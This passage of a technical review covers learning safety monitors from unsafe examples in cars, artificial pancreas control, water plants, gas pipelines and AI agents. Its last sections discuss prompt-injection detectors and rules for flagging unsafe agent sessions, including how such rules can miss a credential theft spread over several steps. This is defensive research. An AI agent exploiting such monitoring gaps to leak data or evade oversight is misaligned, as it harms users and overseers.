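The false alarm rate, calculated from the published accuracy and recall, was about 1% for following and 7% for the cones. A false alarm in one of every fourteen safe passes would be a nuisance on real roads, where cars hit cones in far fewer than 5% of passes. The 96% recall was measured on only about 24 unsafe test runs. The monitor classified the cone runs perfectly when it predicted just 50 steps ahead, but the researchers suspect that this may be too late to avoid a crash.

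One of the formulas for the following task is

F[321,∞)(G(black pixels < 37.6))

It requires that, from some moment after step 321, the camera image always contains fewer than 38 black pixels. Nesterini and colleagues interpret this as a rule against getting too close to a black object, which makes sense when the lead car and the misleading box are both black.

Despite its time operators, the formula checks only the latest image in any recording longer than 321 steps, because in a finite recording a condition holds "from some moment on" exactly when it holds at the last step. The rule is short enough for an engineer to see where it would fail. Behind a white car, the count could stay low right up to a collision, and in a dark tunnel it might never fall below 38.

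The test runs came from the same simulated scenarios as the training runs, and the method assumes noiseless sensors. Nesterini and colleagues expect the formulas to keep working in noisier real conditions but haven't tested this. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses real driving data from Waymo. Its monitors estimate from images whether a car satisfies an STL formula, and conformal calibration achieved the chosen coverage in the tests. The method addresses what the car can't measure directly, but people still have to supply the formulas.

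### Hazards that neither collection contains

Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry ahead, and neither the crash reports nor the simulator includes anything similar. Patrikar and colleagues' system can still use the vision-language model's general knowledge of mattresses and lorries. For this to work, that knowledge must outweigh a set of precedents in which nothing fell off, and the drop in recall from 72% to 50% suggests that it often won't.

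The STL monitor has no general knowledge to draw on. Its written rule about distance would count any collision with the mattress as unsafe, but the learned formula can detect only the warning signs that preceded simulated violations. If a pale mattress adds no black pixels, the robustness stays positive and the monitor gives no warning. The formula itself counts a hazard without precedent as safe, so no change of prompt could correct this error.

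A simulator can produce as many violations as engineers want, but only from causes they thought to include. Crash reports can contain causes nobody anticipated, but many crashes go unreported, including 32% of injury crashes in the US that are not reported to the police, according to an NHTSA estimate cited by Waymo. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) trains a driving model on both real collisions and synthesised high-risk trajectories, and pairs each unsafe trajectory with a safe alternative. Combining the two sources covers more hazards but still misses some.

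For the rest, a monitor would need a third output, "unfamiliar", that triggers caution instead of approval. Dario and colleagues' image checks for the runway camera work this way, but they missed the frosted blur that almost doubled the network's errors. An unfamiliar hazard can look ordinary in every property a monitor measures.

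## Patient-specific hazard rules for the artificial pancreas

Nesterini and colleagues let their search combine measurements in any way its grammar allowed, and one of the resulting rules was about black pixels. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues restrict the search much more. Experts write every rule except for one number, which an optimiser fits to each patient.

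The artificial pancreas treats people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies don't make insulin. A sensor under the skin reads glucose every five minutes, a controller decides how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can push blood glucose below 70 mg/dL, and a severe drop can cause seizures, coma or death. Too little lets glucose climb above 180 mg/dL, which damages tissue. Insulin takes 60 to 90 minutes to reach its full effect and the pump can't remove it, so a monitor has to catch an unsafe command long before the glucose reading looks dangerous. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) counts 92 US recalls of these systems and 2.73 million reports of adverse events in about a decade.

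### Twelve rules with a blank in each

Some glucose rules apply to every patient and don't need to be learned. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) monitors three of them: over 24 hours, glucose should be below 70 for less than 4% of the time, above 180 for less than 25%, and between the two for at least 70%. These rules define good control, but they don't identify which commands will lead to poor control.

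Zhou and colleagues' rules are about commands. The experts start from the two hazards, too much insulin and too little. They then choose four quantities that matter: blood glucose (BG), insulin on board (IOB) and the rate at which each is changing. Insulin on board is insulin from earlier doses that is still acting. No sensor measures it, so the monitor calculates it from the record of doses. Finally, the experts go through the combinations of these quantities with the four possible commands (increase, decrease, keep or stop the insulin) and pick out those that could lead to a hazard. This produces 12 rules in signal temporal logic. One of them is

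G[t₀,tₑ]((BG < target and BG′ < 0 and IOB′ ≥ 0 and IOB > β and keep) ⇒ F[0,T](too much insulin))

The primes stand for rates of change. Under this rule, if glucose is below its target and falling, and insulin on board is above β and not falling, then a command to keep the insulin rate unchanged will lead to an overdose within time *T*. The monitor raises its alarm as soon as everything before the arrow is true.

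The experts know that some β exists but not its value. Most of the other rules also leave a value for insulin on board to be filled in, and one leaves a value for glucose. Fixing the form of the rules keeps each one medically sensible, but it also means that data can't add new rules to the existing twelve.

### Fitting the blank to one patient

The optimiser sets β using runs in which a faulty controller caused a hazard. In an invented example, patient A is sensitive to insulin. In three of patient A's hazardous runs, insulin on board was 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 units when the controller wrongly kept the insulin rate unchanged. Patient B is less sensitive, and the same mistake led to a hazard at 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 units.

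A threshold of zero would catch all six runs, but it would also raise an alarm whenever the other conditions held. The optimiser must therefore favour thresholds close to the data, as with the eight normal landings in the opening section.

Zhou and colleagues build that preference into the loss function. For each hazardous run, *r* is the margin by which the run meets the condition, here IOB − β. The loss is

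e^(−r) + r − 1/(r + e^(−2r))

The loss is 0 at a margin of 0 and dips to about −0.14 at 0.27. It then rises to 0.49 at a margin of 1 and 2.72 at 3, which penalises loose thresholds. It rises faster for negative margins, reaching 1.56 at −1, because a negative margin means the rule misses a hazard. The optimiser must also keep every margin non-negative.

For patient A, a threshold of 1.0 gives margins of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4 and a total loss of 1.37. Raising the threshold to 1.6 cuts the total loss to 0.11, and any higher threshold would miss the first run. The fitted threshold is therefore 1.6 for patient A and, by the same calculation, 3.1 for patient B. If both patients have 2.2 units of insulin on board and the controller keeps the rate unchanged, the monitor issues a warning for patient A but not for patient B.

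TeLEx also seeks tight thresholds, but its score flattens out as the margin grows, so it probably gives the optimiser little guidance when the starting point is far from the data. The *r* term in the new loss keeps rising as the margin grows. In a preliminary test on 50 runs of one simulated patient, fitting with the new loss took 0.02 seconds, compared with 21.79 for TeLEx, and the resulting monitor had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.60.

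### Faults on simulated nights

The researchers tested the monitor on 20 simulated patients. Ten came from Glucosym, a simulator with models of real patients, and ten from the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical tests. The two simulators used different controllers. Each run covered the 12.5 hours after dinner, with no further meals and no exercise.

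The researchers introduced faults into the control software, such as a dose stuck at its maximum or a glucose value that stopped updating. They ran 882 faulty nights per patient, or 17,640 in all. About 34% of the nights in Glucosym and 39% in UVA-Padova became hazardous. They labelled hazards using a standard risk index, which crosses its limits at a steady glucose level of about 77 or 187 mg/dL, and also required the risk to be rising.

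The table compares the monitor with two kinds of neural network and three simpler monitors. Of the simpler monitors, one applies general medical guidelines, one predicts the next glucose reading from a model of the patient's body, and one uses the experts' rules without fitted thresholds.

| Monitor | Glucosym: F1 | Glucosym: miss rate | UVA-Padova: F1 | UVA-Padova: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
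| Medical guidelines | 0.72 | 32% | 0.75 | under 1% |
| Model of the body | 0.71 | 34% | 0.96 | 2% |
| Experts' rules, unfitted | 0.81 | 30% | 0.89 | 4% |
| Neural network, averaged readings | 0.89 | 7% | 0.71 | 56% |
| Neural network, sequence of readings | 0.81 | 6% | 0.95 | 6% |
| Experts' rules, fitted | 0.96 | 2% | 0.97 | 3% |

The fitted rules performed best in both simulators. Two other monitors were almost as good in UVA-Padova but did not do well in the other simulator. The fitted rules' largest gain in F1 over any of these baselines is 37%. An earlier version of the study, from 2021, reported an increase of up to 1.4 times, so its weakest baseline must have been much worse. The newer version's headline figure, an increase of 4.7 times, comes from a separate test on a driving system, where F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.97.

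On average, the alarm came about 100 minutes before the hazard, which is longer than insulin takes to reach its peak effect.

Each five-minute reading counts as a separate case in these scores. The researchers also used a stricter count, which treats the whole stretch before the fault as one case and the whole stretch after it as another. On this count, F1 drops to 0.86 and 0.91 in the two simulators, and the false alarm rate rises from about 1% to 10% and 6%. A neural network trained with a penalty for contradicting the experts' rules has a slightly higher F1 on the stricter count, at 0.87 and 0.92. Precision would be lower on a real device, where faults cause hazards on far fewer than one night in three.

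### Thresholds from other patients

Fitting a monitor to each patient is worthwhile only if shared thresholds perform worse. To check this, the researchers fitted one set of thresholds to 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest. They also tried thresholds fitted only to runs without injected faults.

| Thresholds fitted to | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patient's faulty runs | 0% | 1% | 0.96 |
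| Other patients' faulty runs | 8% | 8% | 0.89 |
| Runs without faults | 27% | 1% | 0.83 |

Shared thresholds caused more false alarms and missed more hazards than patient-specific ones, as one would expect from patients A and B. A threshold of 1.6 units would cause false alarms for B, and one of 3.1 would miss hazards for A. The size of the difference is less certain, because 30% of 20 patients is only six people. The last row shows how much the monitor depends on unsafe examples.

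Those examples are also the main obstacle to using the method. Nobody can give a real patient hundreds of faulty doses to find the danger thresholds, so the faulty runs have to come from a simulator set up to resemble that patient. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the patient's characteristics from records or physical examinations, but they haven't tested how errors in that estimate would affect the thresholds. Even in simulation, faults rarely lead to hazards for some patients. Across ten patients, the share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% to 92.4%. The lowest share leaves about 59 hazardous runs to fit and test 12 rules.

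In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) found a similar problem in controllers. They trained dosing policies with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Policies that kept to the limits on the training patients often broke them on new patients.

Their remedy personalises the glucose forecast but keeps the same limits for everyone. A program called a shield predicts the glucose that would follow each of the policy's candidate doses and penalises those predicted to lead to danger. The prediction combines several shared models of how glucose behaves, weighted to best fit the patient's recent readings, and needs no hazardous runs from that patient. With the shield, two of the stronger policies kept simulated patients' glucose in the healthy range for 13–14% more of the time.

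When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. At 80 or above, it checks its predictions. Between 60 and 80, where the shield might be needed most, it leaves the decision to the policy because small errors in that range had made the shield overreact.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) presents a controller designed to be provably safe without exact knowledge of the patient's parameters.

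### From an alarm to the right dose

An alarm that comes 100 minutes early helps only if the right dose follows. In the 2021 version of the study, automatic correction prevented 54% of the hazards. The experts' rules can also recommend a correction, such as "increase insulin", but they don't specify how much.

*KnowSafe*, by some of the same researchers, adds the missing dose calculation. One neural network predicts glucose up to two hours ahead. If the prediction enters the danger zone, a planning algorithm searches for a path back to the target that the body can follow, meaning that glucose falls by at most 5 mg/dL or rises by at most 3 mg/dL in five minutes. A second network calculates the doses, and its training penalises any that contradict the experts' rules.

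The researchers replayed 6,545 hazardous nights with each safety system in control. Rules alone prevented 50.9% of the hazards, and networks with a planner but no expert knowledge prevented 52.7%. Combining the two approaches prevented 92.8%, and glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL.

They also ran the systems on 11,095 nights that would have been harmless without intervention. *KnowSafe* intervened unnecessarily on 5.4% of them but caused no new hazards. A simpler network, which compares its own dose with the controller's and takes over when they diverge, had prevented 85.4% of the hazards, but it intervened on 96.9% of the harmless nights and caused a hazard on 21.3%. A monitor that changes doses therefore has to be tested for whether it causes new hazards, while one that only sounds an alarm does not.

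### Real meals and changing bodies

Testing automatic correction on people would put them at risk, so all of those results come from simulators. Zhou and colleagues did test the alarm on recordings from a clinical trial in which 168 patients used a commercial artificial pancreas for six months. The fitted rules reached an F1 score of 0.86 and predicted 99.5% of serious events, defined as glucose below 54 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes or above 300 mg/dL for at least two hours.

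The results from these patients' recordings are the best evidence that the method works outside a simulator, because the patients ate, exercised and slept badly as people do in everyday life. But the monitor only analysed recordings, so the results can't show what would have happened if the patients had acted on its alarms. Also, nobody had deliberately introduced faults into their controllers.

One everyday hazard is that patients sometimes don't announce a meal, which they are supposed to do so that the pump can give extra insulin. In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) train a separate detector for each patient to recognise these unannounced meals. They turn the relation between glucose and insulin over time into a greyscale image and classify it as "meal" or "no meal". Personal examples were scarce, as only 5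 of the 12 patients who completed the original study had enough recorded snacks, between 7 and 18 each. The researchers made about 28 images from each snack, but images of the same snack are far from independent.

A patient's sensitivity to insulin can also change. If patient B became more sensitive and hazards began at 2.2 units instead of 3.1, the old threshold would give no warning between those two values. *KnowSafe* acknowledges that such changes require retraining. The clinical recordings were long enough to test how well thresholds fitted in one month work several months later, but the researchers used cross-validation, which doesn't test this because it trains on some days that come after the test days.

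A statistical guarantee would have the same weakness. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) checks each dose with conformal prediction, whose guarantee may no longer hold when the patient changes, even if the device is working correctly.

The range of faults was also limited, since each simulated night had one temporary fault from a fixed list, and the test faults came from the same list as the training faults. The monitor also assumes that the sensor readings are genuine. *KnowSafe* tested it on tampered readings, with the missing values rebuilt from earlier ones, and the share of hazards prevented fell from 92.8% to 88.7%.

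Zhou and colleagues also tested one harder case, in which an attacker knows all 12 rules and interferes only while none of their conditions holds. None of these attacks caused a hazard, which suggests that the rules leave few gaps for the kinds of interference they simulated. They acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by finding a dangerous situation that the rules don't cover.

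## Artificial faults and unseen attacks in water plants and gas pipelines

Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their pancreas monitor on faults from the same list. Real unsafe examples are also scarce in industrial plants, but researchers there have tested monitors on kinds of faults that were missing from the training data. Most of the faults they study are deliberate attacks on a plant's computers.

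SWaT is a small working water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. Six industrial computers, called controllers, read its sensors and operate its valves and pumps. If an attacker alters a controller's program or the messages it receives, a tank may overflow or a pump may run dry. In *Learning from Mutants*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018) tried to detect such attacks from their effect on the water levels. They created the unsafe examples they needed by putting small faults into a simulator that runs the plant's control programs.

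### One wrong line of code

The idea comes from mutation testing, in which software engineers put small errors into copies of a program to see whether their tests catch them. Chen and colleagues' software picks one of the six control programs at random and makes one change to one line, such as replacing "and" with "or" or plus with minus. They chose small changes because they expected attackers to be subtle. Small changes also produce behaviour close to the boundary of normal operation, where examples are most useful for locating it.

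They made 700 of these altered copies, called mutants, and ran them from 20 combinations of starting water levels. Each run lasted 30 minutes, and they logged the levels in five tanks every 5 milliseconds. Only 91 of the mutants ever behaved abnormally.

Even those 91 mutants behave normally until the changed line takes effect, so labelling their whole runs "unsafe" would mislabel many normal moments. To avoid this, the software takes the water levels at some moment in a mutant's run, starts the original simulator from the same levels and runs it for 250 milliseconds. It keeps the moment as an unsafe example if the mutant's levels then differ from the original's, and discards it otherwise. This works because the simulator gives the same result every time. For a real plant, engineers would have to decide how large a difference counts as unsafe.

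Each example consists of ten numbers: the five levels at one moment and the same five 250 milliseconds later. Both sets are needed to show whether a tank is filling when it should be draining. The normal examples come from the original simulator, and the software keeps about as many unsafe ones.

A support vector machine then fits a boundary between the two groups. (MKAD's one-class version, used on flights, had only one group to enclose.) A straight boundary classified 63% of the held-out examples correctly, and a curved one 91%. The curved one recognised 99.3% of the normal examples and 82.8% of the unsafe ones. The curved boundary has no short formula, so it can serve as a monitor but not as a rule that an operator could read.

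At a false alarm rate of 0.7%, a monitor that checked four pairs of readings a second would raise about 2,500 false alarms a day. Chen and colleagues therefore count an attack as detected only if the monitor flags more than 85% of the pairs after the attack begins. Normal operation would rarely come near that share. However, a monitor in use would not have the attack's start time, so engineers would have to choose a time window over which to count.

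### Checking the condition on new normal runs

Chen and colleagues want the learned boundary to be an invariant, a condition that holds whenever the plant runs normally. They test whether it is one with statistical model checking, which uses sample runs to estimate how likely a property is to hold and doesn't need a mathematical model of the plant.

The software starts the original simulator from new water levels and draws pairs of readings from the run at random, one at a time. After each pair, it compares the hypothesis that the classifier is right about more than 91.04% of normal pairs with the hypothesis that it is right about fewer. With a 5% limit on each kind of error, the standard procedure stops once the results are about 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. The classifier passed in all five repetitions.

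That threshold is low, since a classifier that wrongly flagged one normal pair in twelve would also meet it. The threshold is the classifier's accuracy on normal and unsafe examples together, but its accuracy on normal ones alone was already above 99%, so a threshold of 99% would have been more informative. The check also can't show whether the condition is useful, since a classifier that labels everything normal would pass it.

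### What the 55 attacks had in common with the seeded faults

The monitor detected 47 of 55 simulated attacks (85%). The attacks fall into two groups, one more similar to the training data than the other.

| Attacks | Origin | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to control programs | 40 new mutants, made in the same way as the training mutants | 32 |
| False sensor readings and commands | 15 attacks from a benchmark that people had designed for the real plant | 15 |

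The 40 mutants are new cases of a known kind. The monitor missed eight of them, apparently because their effect on the water levels was too small.

The 15 benchmark attacks are better evidence about unfamiliar faults, because their designers had nothing to do with the mutants. But their effects are similar to those of the mutants, since all but two immediately make a valve or pump do something wrong, as a faulty line of code does. In the other two, a false level reading drifted by a millimetre a second, and the monitor detected nothing until the controller responded by switching a valve or pump.

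The test suggests that the monitor can detect a new cause if the physical effect is familiar, but the test doesn't cover unfamiliar effects. The simulator could represent only these 15 of the benchmark's 36 attacks because it models water flow but not chemistry. No one designed an attack to evade this particular monitor, either. The samples are also small, so the true recall could be as low as 78% for the benchmark attacks and 64% for the mutants, based on exact 95% intervals.

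A stricter test would have withheld one type of code change from training, such as every swap of "and" for "or", and checked whether the monitor still detected it. Researchers in Germany ran this kind of test on a gas pipeline.

### Leaving out one kind of attack

*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) uses a public data set from a miniature gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The data set contains 274,628 messages between the pipeline's devices, about 22% of them from attacks. There are 35 types of attack in seven categories, including false sensor readings, commands that change the controller's settings, and scans that look for devices to attack.

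They retrained three published detectors: a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), a support vector machine, and a neural network that reads messages in sequence. They began with ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Then they moved every example of one category from the training messages to the test messages and trained again. They did this for each of the seven categories and then for each of the 35 types, with five folds each time, for a total of 210 training runs per detector.

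| Category withheld | Detector | Recall when trained on it | Recall when withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that change settings | Random forest | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Commands that switch devices | Neural network | 90.3% | 6.3% |
| Messages with unused function codes | Random forest | about 100% | 100% |
| Messages with unused function codes | Neural network | about 100% | 99.9% |

A function code is a number in each message that specifies which operation the device should perform. The withheld attacks in the last two rows used codes that never occur in normal operation. The support vector machine caught only 54.1% of these attacks, so it hadn't reliably learned which codes are normal.

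A second experiment helps explain the exception. Kus and colleagues trained each detector on normal messages and one category of attack, then tested it on the others. Detectors that had seen only scans as attacks often also caught the attacks with unused function codes, and some of the scans use such codes too. Withholding one category had therefore left similar attacks in the training data.

False sensor readings, which fall into a simple and a complex category, show the same effect more precisely. The random forest caught 55.8% of the complex attacks after training on every category except the complex one. It caught 55.0% after training on the simple category alone, so the other five categories added almost nothing.

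The difficulty of such a test therefore depends on how the attacks are grouped. Many types in the settings-change category come in pairs that alter the same setting. Withholding one type often made little difference because the other type in the pair was still in the training data, but withholding the whole category left the random forest with a recall of 2.2%. Kus and colleagues found that categories that make sense to people don't always match what a detector treats as similar.

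### Why random splits hid the problem

The usual evaluation assigns each message to the training or test set at random. The pipeline data contain about 60,000 attack messages, or roughly 1,700 per type, so every type ends up in both sets. The test therefore measures how well a detector recognises more examples of attacks it has already learned, which is the mildest of the four meanings of "unseen" in the opening section. Detectors can also miss new types of attack with little change in precision. When Kus and colleagues withheld attacks from training, precision changed by less than two percentage points, because the detectors missed the new kind but still raised few false alarms.

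Chen and colleagues also measured their 82.8% recall on a random split. Their training and test pairs came from the same mutants, sometimes only milliseconds apart.

*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that the pipeline detectors mostly memorised attacks. The study kept every type of attack in the same data but reduced the number of training examples. The random forest's recall fell from 98.7% with all 48,049 attack messages in the training set to about 44% with 5,000, which is still far more than a real plant could expect to collect. Three examples were enough for one type of attack with an unused function code, but recall for a type that falsifies sensor readings kept rising as hundreds more examples were added.

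### Learning what is normal instead

The alternative is to train on normal operation alone and raise an alarm at anything else. In an invented example, a pipeline's normal pressure is between 5 and 10 units, and every attack in the training data produces false readings of 40 or more. A learner that uses both kinds of reading might set a single upper limit of 25, halfway between the two groups. False readings of 0 or 20 would pass as normal. A learner that uses only the normal readings would set limits of 5 and 10 and catch both, but it would also raise an alarm if the pressure reached 10.4 on an unusually busy day.

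Kus and colleagues cite earlier findings that detectors trained only on normal data generally perform worse and raise more false alarms. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) gives figures for networks that control buildings. Its best detector, a one-class support vector machine, had an average recall of 95.8% over six sets of attacks, none of which it had trained on. Its average precision was 79.8%, so about a fifth of its alarms were false, and on one set 44% were. Precision would be lower in real use, where attacks are much rarer.

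Engineers can reduce false alarms by widening the limits, say to 4 and 11, but they must then decide how far. Wolsing and colleagues note that researchers may choose the margin that works best on a data set containing attacks. A detector described as needing only normal data may therefore have been tuned on unsafe examples, and engineers can't tune it that way at a plant with no recorded attacks.

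Some attacks also look like normal operation. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.832 for its detector on SWaT but only 0.615 on WADI, a water-distribution system. It attributes the lower score partly to three of WADI's 15 attack periods, which involve changes smaller than the ordinary noise in the process. A detector that caught these changes from single readings would also flag a great deal of normal operation.

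Examples of attacks are most useful when they are close to normal operation. Among the pipeline attacks that sent random pressure readings, one type stayed mostly within the normal range, and all three detectors caught far fewer of its messages when Kus and colleagues withheld it from training. However, a random forest trained on only that type also caught others that sent impossible values. It learned more from unsafe examples close to normal operation than from extreme ones, which supports Chen and colleagues' choice of small code changes.

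### Equations for a water tank

Fewer false alarms are possible if the detector has a better model of what is normal. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, present a detector called GeCo that learns an equation for each sensor and actuator from normal records. For one of SWaT's tanks it found

next level = level now + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

An engineer can see that this is right, because the level rises with the inflow and falls with the outflow. The small constant at the end probably comes from noise. GeCo tries the possible combinations of up to three measurements, fits an equation to each and keeps the one with the smallest error.

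In operation, GeCo measures the error between each prediction and the actual reading. It subtracts the average error seen in normal operation and adds the remainder to a running total, which can't fall below zero. If the average error is 0.5 and three successive errors are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, the total rises from zero to 0.4, then 0.9, then 1.2. GeCo raises an alarm when the total exceeds its highest value from normal operation multiplied by a safety margin. Persistent small errors can therefore set off an alarm even if no single one would.

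This helped GeCo detect the slow drift that Chen and colleagues' monitor had missed at first. When a level reading rose by a millimetre a second, GeCo detected it because the flows into and out of the tank didn't explain the rise. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Chen and colleagues assumed that the log held the true levels, so their monitor never received the false readings.

| Detector and data | Attacks | Detected | False alarms |
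|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo, SWaT | 36 | 86.1% | 4 |
| Rules written by experts, SWaT | 36 | 52.8% | 3 |
| GeCo, WADI | 14 | 78.6% | 0 |
| GeCo, an electrical testbed | 50 | 90.0% | 8 |
| GeCo, a city's water network | 14 | 100% | 0 |

GeCo's training data contained no attacks, so all of these attacks were unseen in that sense. The comparison with experts uses 33 rules from earlier publications, such as "if the valve is open, there must be inflow". The researchers had collected 63 rules but dropped 14 as duplicates and 16 because they raised too many false alarms, which shows that writing rules by hand is error-prone too.

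The researchers chose GeCo's safety margin separately for each data set in the table, which raises the same problem of tuning. They also ran GeCo with default settings on 6.7 hours of data from a chemical process, and it detected all five attacks without a false alarm. This test is small, but it suggests that the results don't depend entirely on tuning. Another weakness is the slow search, which took 15 hours on a large server for SWaT and 47 days for WADI.

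The equations also make alarms easier to investigate, because each alarm identifies the sensor or actuator whose behaviour doesn't fit. Six people who work with industrial systems each reviewed three attacks and one false alarm from SWaT. They misinterpreted one of the 18 attack cases, but only three people recognised the false alarm.

GeCo's low number of false alarms depends on the regularity of physical processes. If a pump wears out or the operators change how they run the plant, the learned equations may no longer fit, and normal operation could set off alarms.

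### Repeats of the test since 2025

Studies from 2025 and 2026 repeat Kus and colleagues' finding in other kinds of system. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) compares four detectors on ordinary computer networks. The two trained on attacks were almost perfect on familiar types of attack, but their recall fell drastically on new ones. One of the two detectors trained on normal traffic caught most of the new attacks but raised more false alarms.

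*Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) repeats the single-attack experiment on the network that connects a car's components. A detector trained on false gear messages caught 99.8% of those, 19.4% of random messages and almost none of the other two kinds of attack. The study's alternative, which learns only normal behaviour, caught every attack aimed at a single type of message, but it also flagged 2–5% of normal cases, far too many for a driver to check.

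The problem also affects detectors that protect AI systems. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tests a classifier for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Its accuracy was 100.0% on a random split and 75.5% when the researchers withheld three types of attack from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test texts began with the same 50 characters as a training text, so near-duplicates may explain part of the perfect score.

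Researchers have also looked for ways to train detectors on known attacks without limiting them to those attacks. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, train a neural network that turns each record of network traffic into a point on a sphere. Training pulls the normal records towards a common centre and away from the known attacks. The alarm score of a new record is its distance from that centre, so the detector can flag a new attack that lands far from normal traffic, even if it doesn't resemble a known one.

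One measure of detection is the chance that a random attack gets a higher alarm score than a random normal record. Compared with earlier models, this chance rose by 6.1 percentage points for unseen attacks and by less than 0.01 points for known ones. Testing on a random split of the data would have shown almost none of this improvement. The measure doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would receive, because it averages over every possible alarm threshold, including impractical ones.

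Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, reports that combining several detectors can increase detection and reduce false alarms. *Poster* (2026) finds that the performance of industrial detectors varies with the type of attack, and instead proposes choosing a detector to suit the expected threat. That could help against known threats, but it requires anticipating the attack.

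Learning normal behaviour currently looks like the better defence against new kinds of attack on industrial plants, provided the process is regular enough to predict. The evidence is indirect, because GeCo's tests didn't include the gas-pipeline data on which the other detectors failed. A fair comparison would also need to hold the number of false alarms constant, since any detector can catch more attacks by raising more alarms. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) does this for computer networks. It withholds one family of attacks at a time, retrains every detector and resets each alarm threshold to flag 1% of normal traffic, then measures recall on the withheld family.

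## Safety rules learned from records of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. A trace is the record of one session. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trace can contain the user's instructions, the documents the agent retrieved, each tool call and its result, anything the agent stored in memory, messages to other agents and the final answer.

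Companies collect many such traces, but experts still write most of the safety rules by hand. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that the uses of agents far outnumber the experts in formal specification. It lists learning temporal-logic formulas from traces labelled safe or unsafe as an open problem.

### Who labels a session

Reading a file of passwords and sending an email can each be part of an ordinary task, but doing one after the other may be a data leak. *BraveGuard* (2026) therefore labels whole sessions instead of single actions. But a label for a whole session doesn't identify the action that made it unsafe.

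People can label a few hundred sessions by hand, as was done for AutoSpec. Labels could also come from users, who approve or reject a deployed agent's riskier actions as it works. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic warns that approval can become a habit. A learner that treats every approval as a normal example will then learn to permit whatever users approve out of habit, just as a learner can mistake unstable aircraft approaches for normal ones because they ended in a landing.

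### Repairing a ban on deletion

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules written by experts. Each rule combines predicates about a single event, such as "the command is destructive" or "the target is a temporary file". A session counts as unsafe if any rule is true of any event in it.

AutoSpec improves the rules by counterexample-guided repair. It runs them on the labelled sessions, collects the mistakes and looks for edits that would fix them. It can narrow a rule that raises a false alarm by adding a condition or an exception, and it can broaden the rules after a miss by dropping a condition or adding another rule.

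Each domain has 16 to 24 predicates, which allow too many possible edits to try them all. AutoSpec therefore uses inductive logic programming to find a small combination of predicates that separates the missed unsafe sessions from the false alarms. *World2Rules* used inductive logic programming to write the rules themselves, while AutoSpec uses it only to suggest predicates for an edit.

In an invented example, the data contain 10 unsafe and 10 normal sessions, and the experts' rule raises an alarm at any destructive command. It raises six false alarms, five of them for deletions of temporary files. AutoSpec tries several edits to the rule and scores each on all 20 sessions.

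| Rule | Unsafe sessions caught | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | 8 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Destructive command on a system file | 4 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Destructive command, except on a temporary file | 8 | 1 | 0.84 |
| The same, or any use of `rmtree` | 10 | 1 | 0.95 |

In the first round, the exception for temporary files has the highest F1 score, so AutoSpec keeps it. Both remaining misses used `rmtree`, a Python function that deletes a whole folder. The first predicate didn't recognise this function, so AutoSpec adds a rule for it in the second round. AutoSpec stops when no edit improves the score, when the score reaches a target, or after a set number of rounds.

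The exception's safety depends on how its predicate is defined. If "the target is a temporary file" is true whenever a command mentions such a file, the exception will also allow a command that deletes a temporary file along with the user's login keys. The labelled sessions give AutoSpec evidence against this exception only if one of them contains such a command.

Rules about single events can also miss unsafe behaviour that spans several events. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, AutoSpec learns the rule "reads credentials and contacts an outside host" from a session in which the two happen at different steps. By their definition, the rule is true only if both hold for the same event, so it would miss the theft in that session. They note that a predicate can include history, such as "has read credentials earlier in the session", but someone has to write that predicate.

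### Were the rules scored on the sessions that shaped them?

The test used 291 sessions. In 191 of them, an agent ran Python code. The 91 unsafe ones came from a benchmark covering 25 kinds of risk, and a language model generated the 100 normal ones as harmless counterparts. The prompts for the normal sessions were written to avoid triggering the security predicates, which probably made the two groups easier to separate. The Python sessions averaged only 1.4 events, so they hardly tested sequences of events. The other 100 sessions came from simulated household robots, and 52 of them were unsafe.

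| Method | Code: F1 | Code: misses / false alarms | Household: F1 | Household: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules | 0.70 | 1 / 31 | 0.49 | 35 / 0 |
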